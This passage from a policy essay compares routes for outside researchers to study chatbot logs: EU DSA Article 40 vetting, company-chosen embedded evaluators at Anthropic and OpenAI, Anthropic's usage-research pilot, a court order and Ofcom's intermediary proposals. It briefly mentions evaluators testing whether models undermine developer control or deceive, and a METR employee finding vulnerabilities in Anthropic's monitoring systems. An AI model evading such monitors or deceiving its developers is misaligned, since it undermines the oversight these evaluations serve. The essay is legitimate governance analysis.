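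The decision may still help vetted researchers, because it shows that the Commission will treat obstruction of research as a breach of the law. But the Republican-led US House judiciary committee released a document about the case and presented it as evidence of secret censorship, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*. The Commission may face the same accusation if it has to force another American company, such as OpenAI, to give researchers data.

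Researchers who ask companies for public data have had more success, though results vary widely by company. *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers*, a WIRED story reposted by Too Long Didn't Read, gives figures from the DSA40 Collaboratory's tracker. Of 46 applications, companies had approved 20 and rejected 14. TikTok approved 11 of 13, while X rejected 11 of 23. The tracker relies on researchers to report their own cases and captures only a small fraction of applications, since TikTok says it approved 130 from the EU in one six-month period. Seiling thinks the true rejection rate is probably higher than the tracker's.

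Approved researchers do not always receive the data they asked for. Of the 27 people in the Irish survey who had used a company's existing access programme, only two received everything they requested, 16 received part of it and nine received nothing. Under the vetted route, coordinators vet researchers instead of the companies, but by mid-September the coordinators had not approved anyone.

### Early delay and faults of design

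Some of the delay should shrink with time. The delegated act arrived late, the first applicants had no Irish guidance, and authorities are still learning what researchers need. Slovenia's regulator, for example, planned to introduce researchers to the rules at an event on 2 December 2026, more than a year after the portal opened. Hunsky (2026), in *AKOS*, reports that the regulator was still building a network of interested researchers and intends to write national guidelines in 2027. Once coordinators have approved a few applications, later applicants can see on the portal what kinds of data and terms are acceptable.

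Other problems come from the rules themselves and will not go away with practice. The most serious is that researchers must specify and justify data they have never seen. *Puppets or partners?* (2026), an article on coordinated propaganda, points out that researchers who are denied broad access may never learn enough to write a narrower request. It proposes requiring platforms to make a minimum set of data available, so that companies and coordinators would no longer decide the scope each time. For a chatbot, the minimum could include prompts, replies, dates, the model's version and any safety flags. The coordinator would still decide who may see them and how.

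The workload is also badly distributed, with most applications ending up in Dublin. Each application can cover only one service, which adds to the number. Goanta and Iamnitchi warn that poorly prepared requests take up space in a long queue. Extensions have no fixed limit, which removes much of the pressure to clear that queue. More staff in Dublin would help, but setting a firm limit on extensions would require changing the delegated act.

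Researchers whose careers depend on publishing may spend months preparing an application, wait most of a year, and then find that peer reviewers can't examine the evidence. Goanta and Iamnitchi suggest that very sensitive research may need new forms of peer review and publication. For chatbot logs, a reviewer could work inside the same secure environment as the researchers, if the rules allowed it.

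### Why the regulators are strict

Regulators have good reasons to be careful with the first approvals. The European Board for Digital Services stresses that the process is new and wants safeguards for personal data, users' privacy, companies' legitimate interests and the running of their services. Coimisiún na Meán says it aims for "rigorous assessment" that respects the rights of everyone involved, and it has put academics who understand data access on its assessment team. It expects stronger protection for more sensitive data, so a request for anonymous totals should be easier to approve than one for personal records.

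An approval also creates more work and legal risk than a typical regulatory decision. Matheson notes that the regulator must weigh a company's confidentiality claims, judge whether a project would improve understanding of systemic risks, and apply several laws besides the DSA. It must also monitor the researchers after they get access. The firm expects court cases to follow quickly. If a company won the first one because the regulator had checked an application carelessly, later applicants would suffer too.

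Companies have argued that researchers cannot be trusted with such sensitive data. Weller finds this hard to accept from businesses that regularly sell data, but a leak by one of the first vetted researchers would make the argument much more persuasive. Goanta and Iamnitchi, despite their refusal, accept the need for strict safeguards and say that as citizens they would be disappointed if there were none.

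These reasons apply even more strongly to conversations about suicide or delusions than to political videos on TikTok. They justify refusing a weak application and demanding a secure environment, but not leaving a team without an answer long after the normal deadline. A refusal with reasons at least shows the team what to correct before reapplying.

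## Whether a regulator or the company should choose the researchers

While researchers waited for the first approvals under Article 40, AI companies gave outside teams access. These teams started work within weeks or months, and some saw material that no regulator has yet ordered a company to share. But the companies chose the teams and kept some control over what they could publish.

### Assessors inside the companies

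In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access. Anthropic acted first. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving such access to staff from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

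METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, and it decides what falls into them. The Ukrainian report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

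OpenAI's programme is narrower. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models undermine their developers' control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, has six weeks from early December to examine OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

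Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) complain that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

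Neither programme appears to include the public's conversations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may see, which covers model versions, source code, training and test data, monitoring systems and technical documents. Transluce will read a large number of transcripts, but they come from training and evaluation runs. Some users' text could still turn up in training data or monitoring records, and the redaction category for customer data suggests that METR may come across some at Anthropic. But the assessors are there to find out whether the models are under control, so the Ghent team would learn little from their work about how often ChatGPT agrees with a deluded user.

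### The invitation that did cover conversations

Anthropic also ran a smaller pilot that did use real chats, described in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic believes this was the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data.

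The researchers wrote questions, such as whether Claude pushes back on the user at any point, and Claude answered them for every chat in the sample. The software, Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio), gave the researchers only tallies and short descriptions of groups of similar chats, so they never saw a conversation. Anthropic's staff read every description before handing it over.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) says the company chose the three groups because they had expertise it lacked, and because it already had relationships with them and trusted them to cope with a rough pilot. Their contracts allowed Anthropic to review their work on grounds of users' privacy, information that could help people misuse Claude, confidential information and accuracy. Otherwise they were free to publish, even if the results were inconvenient.

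Anthropic made the final decision about what data to share. It removed or redacted between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups of chats in each study, and told the researchers why. The safety redactions covered descriptions of how users had got around Claude's safeguards. Those redactions are a sensible precaution, but they would leave a serious gap in a study of whether safeguards work. Anthropic also withheld the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that bad wording had produced misleading groups.

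Mistakes of that kind are hard to catch when nobody can read the chats. The researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could compare Claude's answers with the text, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's own traffic. Anthropic warns that if a question requires Claude to name a problem, Claude will name one in every conversation. If the Ghent team asked "How did the chatbot reinforce the user's false belief?", it could get reports of delusions from conversations that contained none, such as requests for recipes. The software's instructions also slightly favour descriptions of harmful behaviour.

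The pilot went further than Article 40 by publishing the exact outputs the researchers received, so other people can check their conclusions. Vetted researchers are not allowed to show their data even to a peer reviewer. Before Anthropic published the outputs, privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from them, with $1,000 of credit for running Claude, and failed. Their best result was to link one group of chats to a popular open-source project. This is good evidence that summaries can be safe to publish, but the test did not cover whether it is safe to let researchers read transcripts.

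### Facebook's faulty dataset

Social media companies have made similar arrangements, and the best-known, Social Science One, went wrong. Two American professors founded it in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, to give academics access to Facebook's data. Foundations paid for the research, outside academics reviewed the proposals, and Facebook would have no right to approve the findings. On paper, this was much closer to vetting by a regulator than to selection by the company.

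Facebook still controlled the data. It had expected to supply them within months, but privacy concerns delayed the main release until February 2020, and by then the funders had threatened to withdraw. The dataset covered links that people had shared, with random noise added to protect users. In September 2021 the *New York Times* reported that Facebook had left out Americans whose political leanings it could not detect, about half of its American users. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher, discovered the error by comparing the dataset with Facebook's published report on its most widely viewed posts.

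Independent selection of the researchers therefore did not ensure that the data were complete. The error was discovered only because Facebook had published other figures that didn't match. There is no public data to check ChatGPT's logs against, so a coordinator that chose excellent researchers but accepted whatever file OpenAI sent could repeat the mistake.

### Logs by court order

The largest known handover of ChatGPT conversations to outsiders came from a copyright case. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other publishers' cases later joined it in the federal court in Manhattan. On 7 November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million conversations after removing identifying details. In December she refused to reconsider. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026, and OpenAI has since complied.

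The judges did not accept OpenAI's offer to do its own search of the sample. They held that conversations unrelated to the publishers' work were also relevant because they could bear on OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair.

To protect users' privacy, the judges relied on the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order limiting who may see the material and what they may do with it. Judge Stein also rejected a comparison with secretly recorded telephone calls, because ChatGPT's users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI. That reasoning would not satisfy the GDPR, under which giving a company data for one purpose does not permit every other use.

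A lawsuit is a poor way to do research. The publishers chose their own lawyers and experts, who may use the logs only for the case, and the process took two years. The order does show that OpenAI can extract and de-identify 20 million conversations when it has to, so the company would have difficulty telling Coimisiún na Meán that providing a much smaller sample was impractical.

### An independent intermediary

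Britain is considering a body that would stand between researchers and companies. The communications regulator's report to Parliament, Ofcom's *Researchers’ access to information from regulated services* (2025), sets out three options for access to data on online safety. The government could clarify what the law already allows, including data donation. It could make companies run their own access schemes, with a regulator to enforce the duty. Or it could empower an independent intermediary, which might work in one of three ways:

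- It accredits researchers, who then obtain standard types of data from the company.
- It receives requests for specific datasets, including private ones, and works with the company to assess them.
- It provides the data itself, either by storing them or by running a portal to data that stay with the company.

The second model is the closest to Article 40, but it has the company help assess proposals, whereas under Article 40 the company can ask for changes only after the regulator has approved a proposal. Involving the company in the assessment might prevent disputes, but it would also give the company an early look at research it may not like.

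The portal in the third model looks the most promising for chatbot logs. The conversations would stay on the company's servers, and an organisation with no stake in the results would control the researchers' access and record what they opened. Storing the conversations elsewhere would create a second collection of intimate messages for hackers to attack. Ofcom expects any intermediary to be costly and complicated, and it is unsure whether any existing body has the skills to act as one. It also concludes that no single model is likely to meet every researcher's needs.

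Parliament has already given the government the power to create such a scheme, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Evidence from the EU makes Ofcom's second option less attractive. Companies there vet applicants for public data themselves, with very uneven results.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act gives outside researchers no right to conversation logs. It requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but these record how the system operated, and only public authorities can demand them. For general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf. These experts can get access to the model and its source code, but they work on the Commission's questions.

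Under the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act, companies should give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models. This too covers only the models, not their conversations with the public. A researcher in the EU who wants private conversations without the company's agreement or the users' consent can seek them only under Article 40.

### The five routes compared

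| Route | Who selects | What they see | Who can block publication | How fast | Who answers for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 40 | National regulator | The data it approves, possibly full conversations | No one has an express veto, but the access terms may protect confidential information | Four to eight months on paper; no approvals by mid-September 2026 | The company and the research organisation, each for its own handling |
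| Embedded assessors | The company | Models, tests, training and monitoring records | The company, through redactions | One to three months from promise to start | Mainly the company, whose systems they use |
| Anthropic's pilot | The company | Tallies and summaries | The company, on four grounds | About six months to first results | The company |
| Court order | The parties, within limits the judge sets | 20 million de-identified conversations | The judge | About two years | The company for its de-identification; recipients answer to the court |
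| Ofcom's intermediary | The intermediary | Depends on the law | Depends on the law | Untested | Depends on the law; the intermediary too if it stores the data |

Responsibility for a breach is clearest when the conversations never leave the company. Under the GDPR, OpenAI and the researchers' university would each be responsible for their own use of the data. Each must normally report a breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours, and people who suffer harm can claim compensation. If a Ghent researcher copied out the Galway conversation and lost her notebook, the university would probably be responsible. If hackers got into a secure environment that OpenAI ran, OpenAI would have to explain its security, regardless of who was using it.

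An invited team is usually also bound by a contract with the company. The contract helps the company recover its losses but gives the woman in Galway nothing, and she may never learn that it exists. Under Article 40, she could at least find the project on the Commission's portal if she knew to look.

### The case for invitation

Companies can arrange outside access quickly when they want to. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a single month, while coordinators approved nobody in the eleven months after the Article 40 portal opened. But access by invitation was much slower when it involved users' conversations. Anthropic's pilot began in February and produced its first results in August, when two of the three groups had still not finished writing up. The company called the work slow by its own standards and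 expensive to run, largely because of the privacy reviews. A regulator would need similar reviews, so most of the companies' speed advantage disappears for chatbot logs.

The argument from expertise is stronger. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests on a finished model cannot catch problems that arise while the company is still training it or using it internally. People who know the systems also know what to ask for. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

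Invited reviewers can also use evidence that the public never sees. When METR wrote its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it had a version of the report containing five passages that Anthropic removed before publication. It also had a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions about specific parts of the report.

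But METR and Apollo are experts on AI models. Judging whether a reply encouraged a psychotic user to stop taking lithium takes a psychiatrist, and companies have no particular advantage in choosing psychiatrists. A company might also prefer one who already thinks well of its product.

Companies can also invite people and open up products that Article 40 leaves out. Anthropic's evaluators include the consultancy Accenture, which could hardly qualify as a research organisation. Claude is not a designated service, so for now outsiders can study its logs only if Anthropic agrees or users donate their chats. This is a good reason to welcome invitations where the law does not apply, but it matters little for ChatGPT.

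### The case for public vetting

Researchers invited by a company may go easy on it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties could not audit the company, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but banks don't choose their examiners.

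METR's published work is better than this criticism suggests. Being chosen by the company has not so far stopped METR from reaching unwelcome conclusions. It disclosed that its employee had found new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. Its November report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research prompted calls for new regulation, according to NPR.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping rival developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

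OpenAI's terms are stricter. Transluce may publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A short delay makes sense for a security flaw that others could exploit, but less sense for a finding that ChatGPT had been agreeing with deluded users for a year, because those users would benefit from hearing about it at once.

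Under Article 40, researchers promise to publish their results, and the company has no general right to edit them. In practice, the company's influence could depend on who checks the tables and notes before they leave a secure environment. If OpenAI's staff checked them, the company could delay or trim an awkward result in the name of privacy, so the coordinator should give the job to someone outside the company.

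Public vetting should also treat applicants more equally. Anthropic picked groups it already knew. It now invites other researchers to register their interest, but it doesn't have to accept them or explain why it turned them down. Under the EU regime, a coordinator must approve anyone who meets the conditions and give reasons to anyone it rejects. The two approaches could also lead to different decisions about Goodfire. Mowshowitz mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and he thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work. Article 40's condition on commercial interests is meant to catch such ties.

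These advantages remain theoretical until approved researchers get data. A fair procedure that produces no research protects users from bad researchers, but it also prevents good researchers from examining chatbots.

A regulator should choose who reads ChatGPT's logs. Users have not agreed to be studied, so the decision should rest with an authority that has to give reasons and that they can challenge in court. A company has too much at stake to decide alone, since it could exclude its critics or give a favoured partner access that its users would never accept. Letting the company invite researchers is better suited to studies of its models and internal tests, which mostly contain its own secrets.

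Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and keep them independent. The two systems may therefore become more alike. Invited evaluators could also use Article 40. Transluce, for example, is a non-profit research laboratory that takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, and research organisations from outside the EU may apply. Transluce would have to declare the computing power and office space that OpenAI provides. If Coimisiún na Meán approved its application, Transluce could study ChatGPT's conversations with the public without OpenAI's approval for its staff.
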